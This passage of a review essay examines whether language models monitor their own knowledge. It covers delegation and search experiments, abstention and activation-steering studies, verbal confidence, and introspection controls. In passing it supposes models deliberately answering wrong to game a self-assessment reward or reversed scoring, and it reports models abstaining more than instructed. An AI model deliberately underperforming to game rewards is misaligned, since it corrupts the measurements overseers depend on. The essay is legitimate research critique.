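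In most conditions, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for the case at hand. This makes the experiment a good measure of boldness. They calculated that GPT-5-mini would refer half of its cases at a stated accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. But a model that is given its likely accuracy in the prompt can use that figure without monitoring anything.

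The link between confidence and delegation in You and colleagues' study is more relevant to self-monitoring, since the prompt didn't reveal the model's own chance of being right. However, their analysis adjusted only for the expert's accuracy and the costs, not for features of the question. This matters because Ackerman's results show that a model can seem to follow its confidence when it is actually responding to how hard the question looks.

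One of their later results points to the same conclusion. In another task, a simple program outside the model decided when to consult the expert. It did just as well using the model's average accuracy as using the model's stated confidence in each answer, so the individual ratings added nothing useful for this purpose.

### Searching for what a model can't know

The tube task works because the experimenter controls what the ape knows. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) came closest to this with language models in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* They wrote 200 questions about details from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, when, as far as they knew, the models' training had already ended. They wrote another 200 about widely known facts. One news question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a certain day, and one question about widely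 known facts was which international agreement regulates trade in conventional arms. The news questions correspond to trials with the screen, and the others to trials in which the ape watches.

Five commercial models could answer, search the web, or choose "not enough information". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others, a larger difference than any group of apes or monkeys showed with the tubes. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and chose "not enough information" on 59% of the rest, even though a search could have found the answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan couldn't interpret the results for the other two models because of faults in how their software detected searches and extracted answers.

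The wording of the questions helped distinguish the two kinds. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 others. Without such a cue, the rate of searching on news questions fell from 98% to 82% for GPT-5 mini, from 99% to 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and from 34% to 2% for Mistral Small.

The remaining 82% and 77% are still high, but they don't show that the models detected a gap in their own knowledge. A question about one day's price change in one city sounds like news even without a date, so a person who knew nothing about either model's training could probably sort most of the 400 questions correctly. Pathirage and Srijomkwan accept this, and say their scores measure what triggers a search in particular products, not metacognition in a strict sense.

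Call partly avoided a similar problem with the apes by rattling the food, which made a sound that only some of them could use. An equivalent test for language models would keep the question the same and change what the model knows. Researchers could train two copies of a model on different sets of news articles, then ask both copies about all the articles. If each copy searched mainly for the facts it hadn't learned, the wording couldn't explain the difference. The two sets would need to cover similar subjects in similar styles, so that the copies couldn't just learn which topics they knew about.

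Other studies compare a model's searching with what it knows. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) estimates a model's knowledge by having it attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools, and finds that models often call a tool for problems they could have solved unaided. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining to answer questions that have none, and that excessive searching is most common in models built for reasoning. A habit of searching would explain these results at least as well as monitoring of their own knowledge. Such a habit might also explain why the capuchins peered into tubes where they could never see the food.

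Some systems that ask questions or look things up at a cost don't test the model's own judgment. In *The Curious Language Model* (2025), a program called CuriosiTree, rather than the model, decides which question to put to a patient. It simulates how much each question would narrow down the diagnosis and weighs that against the question's cost. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) describes a separate detector, trained on the model, that scores whether the model needs a tool. If such a detector works, the model contains information about its limits, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

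Clarifying questions are even less like the tube task. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) is about getting models to ask users for goals and requirements they have left out. Anyone reading the request can see that this information is missing. A model can therefore ask which city a traveller is leaving from by detecting a gap in the message, without detecting anything about itself.

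## Changing a model's internal confidence and measuring its choices

Ackerman found that models' confidence partly predicted which questions they delegated, but something else, such as how hard a question looks, could affect both confidence and delegation. A more direct test is to change the confidence and see whether the choice changes, much as Miyamoto's group silenced parts of monkeys' brains and recorded their bets. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind as part of a four-phase study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

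### Answering with and without a way out

In phase 1, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and could not decline to answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, and another language model wrote the wrong options, some of them far-fetched. One question asked who won an engineering award in 2010, and the options included the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

The probability a model gives its chosen option in this phase is its baseline confidence. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers recalculated them at a higher temperature. They chose the temperature that made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on 1,000 other questions, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. At that temperature, an answer with a raw probability of 97%, where the other three options have 1% each, has a calibrated confidence of about 50%.

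Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. According to the prompt, some questions might have no correct answer, and the model should abstain if no option was clearly right. In fact, every question had a correct answer.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in phase 1. In phase 2 it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%, so it was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered (30.0 out of 43.4).

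This is a small improvement. Choosing which questions to answer at random would have given GPT-4o an accuracy of 63.7%, and its actual choices raised that by 5.4 percentage points out of a possible 36.3. It could have reached 100% because it answered only 434 questions in phase 2, and it could have picked them all from the 637 it had got right in phase 1.

About 60% of GPT-4o's abstentions (337) were on questions it would have answered correctly if its answers had stayed the same in phase 2. This figure is rough because the model favoured a different answer then on 18% of the questions.

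GPT-4o's confidence was an imperfect guide to its accuracy, but that explains only part of the shortfall. According to the supplement, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74.6% of the time. Assuming confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, GPT-4o would have got about 82% right if it had answered only the 434 questions where its baseline confidence was highest. The main text gives 90% instead of 74.6%, apparently for the calibration questions, which would raise the 82% to about 94%. With either figure, GPT-4o left much of the information in its baseline confidence unused.

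The other three models did not gain much either:

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained in phase 2 | Right when it chose to answer | Best possible with that many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 100% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 76% |

The accuracies for Qwen and Gemma in the fourth column are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Kumaran and colleagues report. Their text gives slightly higher accuracies, 73.1% and 60.5%, which don't match those shares. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

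### The implicit threshold

A model can abstain inefficiently and still base its choices on confidence. To find out what predicted abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)))

Difficulty was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, with the options in a different order each time. The *implicit threshold* is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and abstain. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77%. The change from abstaining to answering was gradual, and with difficulty held at its average, their estimates amount to roughly:

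Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − 77)/20))

where C is the confidence in percent. On this formula, GPT-4o would abstain on 73% of questions where its confidence was 57%, and on 27% of those where it was 97%. A sharp cut-off would make better use of the same signal, so the gradual change helps explain why GPT-4o's accuracy rose so little.

The exact threshold is doubtful. In the supplement, the regression with confidence as its only predictor has β₀ = 2.75 and β_C = −4.87, which gives a threshold of 56%. The regression with every predictor gives about 77%. Both were fitted to the same 1,000 choices, and the extra predictors had little effect, so the two thresholds should be much closer.

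Confidence was clearly the best predictor, though. The researchers also measured how well text from Wikipedia matched each question, and summarised the question's wording in ten numbers derived from a language model's representation of it. With all the predictors on a common scale, the effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times as large as that of difficulty, the Wikipedia match or any of the ten numbers. Adding difficulty as a predictor alongside confidence hardly improved the predictions.

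These controls are better than those in most animal studies, but they don't cover everything an outsider could use. The ten numbers capture only 23% of the variation in the question representations, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 of the 1,000 questions. The difficulty measure is based on how often GPT-4o was right, so it could miss a question that looks obscure but that GPT-4o usually gets right.

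All four models answered the same questions, so the researchers could run a stronger control without new data. They could check whether DeepSeek's confidence predicts GPT-4o's abstentions as well as GPT-4o's own confidence does. If it did, the link between GPT-4o's confidence and its abstentions would not be evidence that GPT-4o was using information only it had.

### Steering Gemma 3

Activation steering requires access to a model's activations, so for phase 3 the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights Google has released. As Gemma processes a prompt, each layer adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Steering adds a fixed vector to this stream.

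Kumaran and colleagues built the vector as follows:

1. They ran Gemma on a separate set of questions with the abstention option available, and kept the ones it answered correctly.
2. For each of these, they subtracted its confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer.
3. They took 25 questions with a large difference and 25 with a small one, balanced so that Gemma had chosen each of the four answer positions about equally often.
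4. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt for each group, and subtracted the second average from the first.

Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident. The researchers scaled the vector to 3% of the usual size of the residual stream at each layer, then multiplied it by factors between 0.5 and 2. They steered Gemma on 500 questions they had not used to build the vector.

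Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Disruption of the network alone would not explain this, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects.

Steering had much less effect on how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. When it answered only 33.5% of the questions, it got 59.2% of those right, and when it answered 93%, it got 53.7% right. Gemma could get about 55% of all the questions right when it had to answer, so in principle it could have answered a third of them without an error. In the terms used for the monkeys' bets, steering changed Gemma's boldness far more than its type-2 sensitivity.

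To find out how steering worked, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, called a mediator. Their main mediator was the change in Gemma's confidence in its best answer minus the change in its confidence in abstaining. The second was a change in policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence in its best answer.

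| Route from steering to abstention | Effect (in log-odds) | Relative to the total effect of −0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence moves between abstaining and answering | −0.55 | 67% |
| The policy changes | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither of these | −0.32 | 39% |

The effects add up to more than the total because the analysis is non-linear. Kumaran and colleagues emphasise that the first two routes together account for 93%, but the remainder is larger than this suggests. When they controlled for question difficulty, the first route's share rose slightly, to about 71%.

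### Telling the model when to abstain

In phase 4, the researchers prompted the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer if this likelihood was above a threshold, T%. Otherwise, it was to choose a fifth option, which meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" for advice. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, so each model faced about 11,000 trials.

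GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. Its baseline confidence from phase 1 still predicted its choices, with an effect about as large as the threshold's (1.09 against 1.03). Difficulty had an effect of only 0.05.

A calibrated model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to abstaining when T reached its confidence. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to do either was about:

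T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained when the instruction implied that it should answer. At 60% confidence, it switched at a threshold of only about 10%. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed, and its choices were too sensitive to its confidence. For Gemma, the number multiplying C was 0.66, compared with 1.80 for GPT-4o, so Gemma's choices were less sensitive to confidence than the instruction required.

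Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about one percentage point.

With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one on which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way was bound to make the threshold look effective in Gemma's results, but it didn't guarantee that confidence would have an effect. Gemma's sensitivity to phrasing also shows how much this phase depends on verbal instructions, which experiments with monkeys avoid.

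Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model first forms its confidence and then compares it with the threshold. Their results fit this account, but would also fit a simpler process in which a higher number in the prompt makes abstaining more attractive and a strong answer makes it less attractive. Similarly, the animal in the response-strength model becomes more likely to opt out as the strength of its opt-out response rises.

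### What verbal confidence predicts

After phase 1, the researchers also showed each model the question, the options and its answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The model chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

This *verbal confidence* predicted accuracy poorly. GPT-4o gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only 54.6% of the time, where 50% is chance. The best of the four models reached 60.4%. Yet verbal confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions in phase 2 about as well as calibrated confidence did, and the two together predicted them better than either alone. The same was true of the other models. Adding verbal confidence also improved the predictions in phase 4, though only slightly for DeepSeek.

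Verbal and calibrated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that verbal confidence reflects a separate evaluation of the answer, and that this evaluation also contributes to the decision to abstain.

However, two measures can each improve a prediction even when both reflect a single process. Suppose abstention depends only on the strength of the best answer, and two instruments each measure this strength with some error. Using both gives a better estimate of the strength than using either alone, so each improves the prediction of abstention.

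In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) looked further into what verbal confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. The design resembles the rats' waiting task, except that the model's confidence rating was separate from its decision.

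Across eight models, verbal confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference averaged 16 percentage points, on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The four models that reasoned at length before answering showed the same pattern. The probability a model assigned to its answer predicted both outcomes about equally well.

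In the four models that did not reason first, Kumaran then removed the part of verbal confidence that the answer's probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (64% in the median case) but not correctness (49%). Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were just a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

That argument works only if the noise affects the rating but not the later decision. Suppose a model's internal sense of an answer equals the evidence plus some error, and this sense determines both its rating and whether it abstains. The error would then help predict abstention but not whether the answer is right, so the remainder would behave much as Kumaran found. In a few cases the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which random error would not explain, but this reversal was not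 consistent across models.

The model's ratings and decisions might also agree because both prompts contain the same question and answer, and in both cases the model is in effect asked to judge whether the answer is good enough. Features of the text could therefore influence both responses in the same way. To test this, one could ask a different model to rate the answers. If its ratings predicted the first model's abstentions equally well, the agreement would not be evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they had models judge each other's temperature.

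If the first model's own ratings did better, they would mostly show whether the model was about to stand by its answer, even though they are supposed to describe the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran describes verbal confidence as a partial self-report of the model's readiness to commit, and warns that a report may track something other than what its words describe.

### Did steering change confidence or the choice?

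The steering experiment is meant to show that confidence causes abstention, but adding the vector might push Gemma towards or away from the abstention option without changing its confidence. This is because the vector came from comparing cases where Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with cases where it only slightly preferred it.

The main mediator has the same problem. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when its confidence in its best answer was lower than its confidence in abstaining. The mediator is the change in the difference between these two numbers. Anything that makes Gemma abstain on a question it would otherwise have answered must therefore reduce this difference, even if it doesn't affect how Gemma assesses the answers.

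A hypothetical intervention makes this clearer. Suppose Gemma gives its best answer 37%, abstaining 25% and the other three answers 38% between them. (The first two figures are Gemma's averages without steering.) The intervention doubles the weight of the abstention option and does nothing else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 37% | 30% |
| Abstain | 25% | 40% |
| Other three answers | 38% | 30% |
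| Best answer's share among the four answers | 49% | 49% |

Gemma now abstains. Its confidence in the best answer has fallen by about 7 points, but only because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. The relative probabilities of the four answers haven't changed. The mediation analysis would still treat this as a transfer of confidence from answering to abstaining. Because the probabilities have a fixed total, it also isn't surprising that changes in confidence in the best answer and in abstaining correlated at −0.89 in the experiment.

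Kumaran and colleagues say they built the vector from phase 2 because they wanted to change the confidence that the model uses when deciding whether to abstain, and phase 1 has no such decision. But in phase 4, they found that confidence measured while abstention is possible predicted abstention almost completely. They concluded that it already contained the outcome of the decision, so they used confidence from phase 1 as their predictor. The same concern applies to the probabilities in the steering experiment.

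A separate concern is that easy questions might respond more to steering and also produce fewer abstentions. The supplement's controls for difficulty address this, but they can't separate confidence in the answers from a preference for abstaining.

The vector probably partly reflects Gemma's confidence in its answers. The two groups of questions used to build it differed more in Gemma's confidence in its best answer (64% against 29%) than in its confidence in abstaining (12% against 27%). Excluding the abstention option, the best answer's share among the four was about 73% in the first group and 40% in the second. The experiment therefore shows that a direction in Gemma's activations related to confidence can cause or prevent abstention, but not how much of the effect came from confidence in the answers.

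The researchers could learn more from their existing trials by calculating the best answer's share among the four answers with and without steering. They excluded the abstention option in this way when comparing phases 1 and 2, but they don't report the result for steering. Another test would reverse the instruction, telling Gemma to choose option 5 when it was *sure* of its answer. A vector that raised confidence should then make Gemma choose option 5 more often, while one that only discouraged option 5 would make it choose that option less often.

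### Steering without an abstention option in the vector

Kumaran later removed part of the problem in an experiment with Gemma 4 31B. The new vectors came from activations recorded just after the model had answered, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. One vector was the difference in activations between the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and the 100 with the lowest. The other was calculated the same way using calibrated confidence.

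The two vectors overlapped, so Kumaran removed the shared part from each. He then added what remained of each vector at the end of the later prompt, where the model decided whether to abstain. Each vector changed how often the model abstained. With the verbal-confidence vector, pushing towards low confidence raised abstention more than pushing towards high confidence lowered it, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway.

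This is better evidence that confidence matters, because the vectors no longer came from a comparison with the abstention option. The model also decided whether to stand by an answer it had already given, rather than choosing between the four answers and abstaining in a single next token.

The vectors might still encode the decision to abstain. Kumaran could predict from activations recorded just after the answer whether Gemma 4 would later abstain, and did so far better than he could predict whether the answer was right (94% against 66%, where 50% is chance). The activations fell into two fairly distinct groups, one for answers the model would keep and one for answers it would withdraw. Verbal confidence was lower for the second group, so a vector built from high and low ratings would partly separate the two. Steering with that vector could then act on a decision the model had in effect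 already made.

The experiment also covers only one model. Kumaran did not try to separate the effects of the verbal and calibrated confidence vectors in Gemma 3 because the two were so similar (cosine similarity of about 0.80).

### Whether the studies find a second-order state

Even if steering acts on confidence in the answers, a first-order account could also explain the result. An animal that declines because no answer attracts it strongly would decline more often if someone weakened its attraction to every answer. Evidence for a second-order state has to come from something that affects abstention independently of the strength of the answers.

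Kumaran and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 3's activations during phase 1, just before it answered. They could estimate both verbal and calibrated confidence fairly well from these activations. Once they had accounted for the activations, knowing one measure did little to help them estimate the other. They conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state.

The activations also helped predict whether Gemma would abstain in phase 2, even after the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence and the probabilities of all four answers. Given one question on which Gemma later abstained and one it answered, this prediction correctly identified which was which 75% of the time. The result barely changed when the researchers controlled for the question's difficulty, its wording and the Wikipedia match. The activations therefore contained information related to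 Gemma's later choice that was not in its answer probabilities.

This is the most interesting result for a second-order account, but Kumaran and colleagues say they don't know what the extra information is. It could be an estimate of how reliable the answer is. It could also be a feature of the options, such as how well they fit the question, that makes Gemma more likely to abstain but represents nothing about Gemma's own state. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, and ten numbers summarising the question can't account for all of it.

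The researchers write that the pattern is consistent with a second-order interpretation but does not "uniquely establish" it. They also say that abstention doesn't depend on "privileged access to answer correctness", by which they mean that Gemma showed no sign of having information about which answers were right beyond its two measures of confidence. The study does not test for privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense.

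No other group seems to have published a replication of the steering experiment. The closest related work, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), gives Qwen 2.5 7B a task based on the populations of two cities and then lets it abstain. The difference between the populations is a graded measure of difficulty, like the strength of motion in the monkeys' dots. Researchers could use such a task to weaken the evidence and steer the model's confidence separately, then check whether the two have the same effect on its choices.

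## Whether wordless tests escape what models learned from human text

When a language model outputs the letter for "delegate", it makes no claim about its inner states, so researchers don't have to decide whether to believe a self-report. Ackerman also points out that his games require arbitrary, unfamiliar responses, which makes it harder for a model to repeat something from its training text.

However, the same network, trained on human text, produces both the letter and the sentence "I'm not sure", so that text could affect the choice of letter as well as the verbal report.

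### Imitating behaviour as well as speech

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that training on human data can also spoil behavioural evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel (essay reproduced by York University's YFile, 2023). A system that feels nothing could use human data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it can feel. They call this the *gaming problem*, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

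One of their examples is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps train doctors. When someone presses on it, it shows a pained expression modelled on a typical human response. The same expression would be good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot's designers copied the expression without copying whatever causes it in people.

Andrews and Birch accept an octopus nursing a wound as evidence of pain because the octopus hasn't learned from human data what people find convincing. Birch makes the same point about mice in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. For machines, the two philosophers want tests of deeper features, such as the kinds of computation a system performs. They think research on a wide range of animals has to come first, to find out which features matter.

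Adapting an animal experiment to test a model doesn't by itself avoid the influence of the human text it learned from. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a study of language models based on an experiment with hermit crabs, which abandoned their shells when electric shocks became strong enough. Even an AI's choices reach the experimenter as text, and Birch comments in the article that an AI has no behaviour as such, because there is no animal.

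The gaming problem is less serious for metacognition than for pain, though. A robot can copy a wince without being damaged, but a model that copied how people skip exam questions would skip the ones people find hard. To skip the ones it would get wrong itself, it needs some information about its own errors. Imitation can still explain part of a model's success at this, because people and models find many of the same questions hard.

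### Five routes from human text to a choice

What a model learned before the test could affect its choices by at least five routes:

| Route | What it would produce | Control that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions explain the task in words | Declining changes with the wording even when the payoffs stay the same | Arbitrary response labels whose effects the model learns from points alone |
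| Human text shows which questions people find hard | The model declines those questions even when it can answer them | A predictor that sees only the question |
| Developers reward the model for declining | The model declines questions like those in its training | New kinds of question, with no feedback |
| The model has learned facts about its own abilities | It declines whole subjects that such models are known to be bad at | New knowledge or preferences that no existing text describes |
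| The model recognises the experiment | It produces the expected pattern in familiar designs but not in altered ones | Reversed payoffs, or training on text that leaves such experiments out |

Instructions can encourage a model to decline. In the prompt for their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Ackerman explains in his prompt what the seemingly arbitrary letters do, so a model can connect them with what it has learned about teammates and asking for help.

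A stricter test would leave out the explanation. Suppose the model can answer A, B, C or D, or choose K, and is given only the points it earns. Right answers earn 1 point, wrong ones lose 1, and K always earns half a point. Once the model chooses K mainly for questions it would get wrong, the experimenter moves to a new subject and stops showing the points, much as researchers deferred feedback for monkeys. If the model still used K this way, neither the wording of the instructions nor correction during the test could explain it.

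This control has limits too. A model could work out that K is the safe option and treat it as if the prompt had said so. It could also learn a rule from the examples, such as choosing K for chemistry questions, without monitoring anything.

### When the type of question predicts most declines

Suppose a test has 500 questions about famous people and 500 about obscure towns. When two models have to answer everything, each gets 400 of the first kind right and 150 of the second. Both then decline 50 questions about people and 350 about towns, but they choose them differently:

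| Questions | Number | Model 1 declines | Model 2 declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, right at baseline | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| Famous people, wrong at baseline | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Obscure towns, right at baseline | 150 | 105 | 90 |
| Obscure towns, wrong at baseline | 350 | 245 | 260 |

An observer would be right 80% of the time if they guessed that each model would answer every question about people and decline every question about towns.

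Model 1 declines questions based only on their type. It declines 10% of questions about people and 70% of questions about towns, whether or not it would have got them right. Over the whole test, it declines 57% of the questions it would have got wrong and 26% of those it would have got right. That gives a d′ of 0.80, even though the model has no information about any particular answer.

Model 2 declines 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 20% of those it would have got right, a gap of 44 percentage points. Model 1 has a gap of 30 points from the type of question alone. Only the remaining 14 or so points could reflect a private cue, and a finer public cue could also explain them, since the model might decline more often when a town is smaller.

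Subtracting the effect of question type can also remove the effect of genuine monitoring. A model that detected all its errors would decline more questions about towns too, because it gets more of them wrong. The remainder therefore shows only how much of the pattern the known cues fail to explain, not how much the model monitors itself.

### Rewards for declining in monkeys and models

During post-training, developers often reward a model for saying that it doesn't know. The associative objection to the animal experiments applies to this training almost unchanged. A model rewarded for declining questions about private individuals may then decline similar questions, just as a monkey may learn to avoid boxes of a certain density.

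The response-strength account carries over as well. Suppose the four answers have scores z₁ to z₄, and declining has a score b that is the same for every question. The probability of declining is:

P(decline) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(zᵢ))

For a familiar question, one of the four answers has a score of 4 and the others 0. For an unfamiliar question, all four have a score of 0. If b is 0, the model declines 2% of familiar questions and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If tuning raises b to 2, it declines 11% and 65%. The tuning taught the model only to decline more often, but most of the new declines fall on unfamiliar questions.

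Animals and language models may also differ in how they acquire a useful opt-out strength, b. Crystal and Foote suggested that a monkey could find one during the experiment from how quickly food arrived. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so if it gets no feedback, it must already have a suitable b when the test begins.

However, showing that a test item is new is harder with a model than with a monkey. Experimenters know most of a laboratory monkey's history with boxes of dots and can show it a photograph it has never seen. A model's training covers almost every topic, and companies seldom publish all of the training data. Transfer to new material is therefore weaker evidence in a model than in a monkey.

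Researchers can also rerun a model's reward history, which is impossible with a monkey. They could tune one copy of a model to decline trials and leave another unchanged, then compare how well each copy's choices to answer or decline track its errors.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models with rewards that anyone can inspect. In one conversation the model answered a trivia question. In a separate one it said "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answer. The reward amounts to:

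R = C + A

C is 1 if the answer is right, and A is 1 if the "yes" or "no" matches whether it is right. Otherwise, each is 0. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p on average by saying yes and 1 by saying no, so it should say yes when p is above 50%. Under R, deliberate errors never raise the reward, but if the researchers had rewarded only A, a model could have earned the maximum by getting every answer wrong on purpose and always saying no.

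Before training, one of the models, Qwen2.5 3B, said yes to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards the figures were 71% and 31%, and its d′ had risen from 0.29 to 1.02. That is slightly above the values for GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), although both answered far more questions correctly. Qwen's accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so its self-assessment was not the only thing the training changed.

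The training improved self-assessment in other languages and on other sets of questions. The researchers also taught the models made-up facts, then rewarded self-assessment only on ordinary trivia. The models still became better at judging which of the made-up facts they knew.

This is good evidence against two of the five routes. Text about the real world doesn't reveal which invented facts a particular model has retained, and the rewards never concerned those facts. The wording may still have helped, for instance if the models forgot dates more often than names. They may also have learned to say yes whenever an answer came strongly, which would be a first-order rule.

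### Stored facts and recognised experiments

Training text contains a great deal about language models, including what they are bad at. A model could decline questions about recent events because it has learned that models like it have a training cut-off, without checking whether it knows the answer.

Ackerman accepts that developers may have taught some models which kinds of question they are good or bad at. He replies that models from several companies showed the effect, and did so on obscure questions that nobody is likely to have trained them for. This reply is partly convincing. Knowing that language models are unreliable about obscure details would not help a model decide which of 500 obscure questions to delegate, though knowing more specific facts about its own abilities could.

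The best way to exclude such facts is to give the model a property that no text describes. Plunkett and colleagues did this in a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each choice depended on five attributes, such as size or price, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

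The models then reported how much each attribute mattered, in conversations where they couldn't see their choices. Their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that governed those choices. The original models' reports were nearly uncorrelated with those weights, so the trained models had not guessed from what people usually want.

Plunkett and colleagues accept that the training may also have stored a fact about each preference, which the model later retrieved. Researchers could test this by steering a preference while the model is choosing. If the model's report changed with the steered preference, the report could not have come only from a stored fact.

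A model might also pass a wordless test because it recognises the experiment. Published accounts of the monkey studies may well be in its training text, and if it recognised the design, it could produce the expected result by declining whatever looks hard. Andrews and Birch point out that their own essay will enter the training data of some models.

Reversing the scoring would make that script fail. The model might earn a point for keeping a wrong answer and lose one for keeping a right one. The experimenter would have to record the answers before reversing the scoring, since a model rewarded for errors could make them on purpose. A model with usable information about its errors would discard the answers it thought were right. But a model that relied on question type could reverse its choices just as easily, so this control works only when combined with a predictor that is given only the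 question.

In principle, researchers could also train a model on text without any expressions of doubt, exam advice or accounts of metacognition experiments. This would be expensive, and a filter would miss some of the material. Even perfect filtering would leave a public cue, because some names appear in the text thousands of times and others only once. The model could learn to decline questions that contain rare names, and anyone who counted the names could predict its choices.

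### Predicting labels drawn from a model's own activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment whose labels have no meaning in themselves. The researchers adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. A model processed short first-person sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the model's activations, measured how far they pointed in a chosen direction, and converted the result into a label, 0 or 1. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one.

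Some directions came from a classifier trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction, and did better with components that explained more of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

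Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection, privileged access and a second-order computation, and argue that this experiment fails the first. The labels come from activations that the sentence itself produces. Some of the labelled sentences describe bad behaviour, such as one about telling a baby "I hated her when she cried", and a reader who notices this can predict the next label without seeing any activations.

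They ran two controls on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

- They shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, which gave a direction with no clear meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.
- They trained a simple classifier on the numbers the network looks up for each token before its first layer does any processing. With as many examples as the models had seen, it predicted the labels from principal components at least as well as the models did.

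They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a prompt made a false claim, for instance that a man had worked in London when he had worked in Paris. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favoured the true answer and the false one, and sorted each measure into three levels. The model then had to predict the levels. Singh's classifiers saw only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing else from the prompt:

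| | Model's own predictions | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were picking up how common the names are.

The shuffled labels are not decisive, because a model that monitored its activations only coarsely would fail this control too. A direction with no clear meaning may also explain little of the variation in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found that directions that explain little variation are harder to predict.

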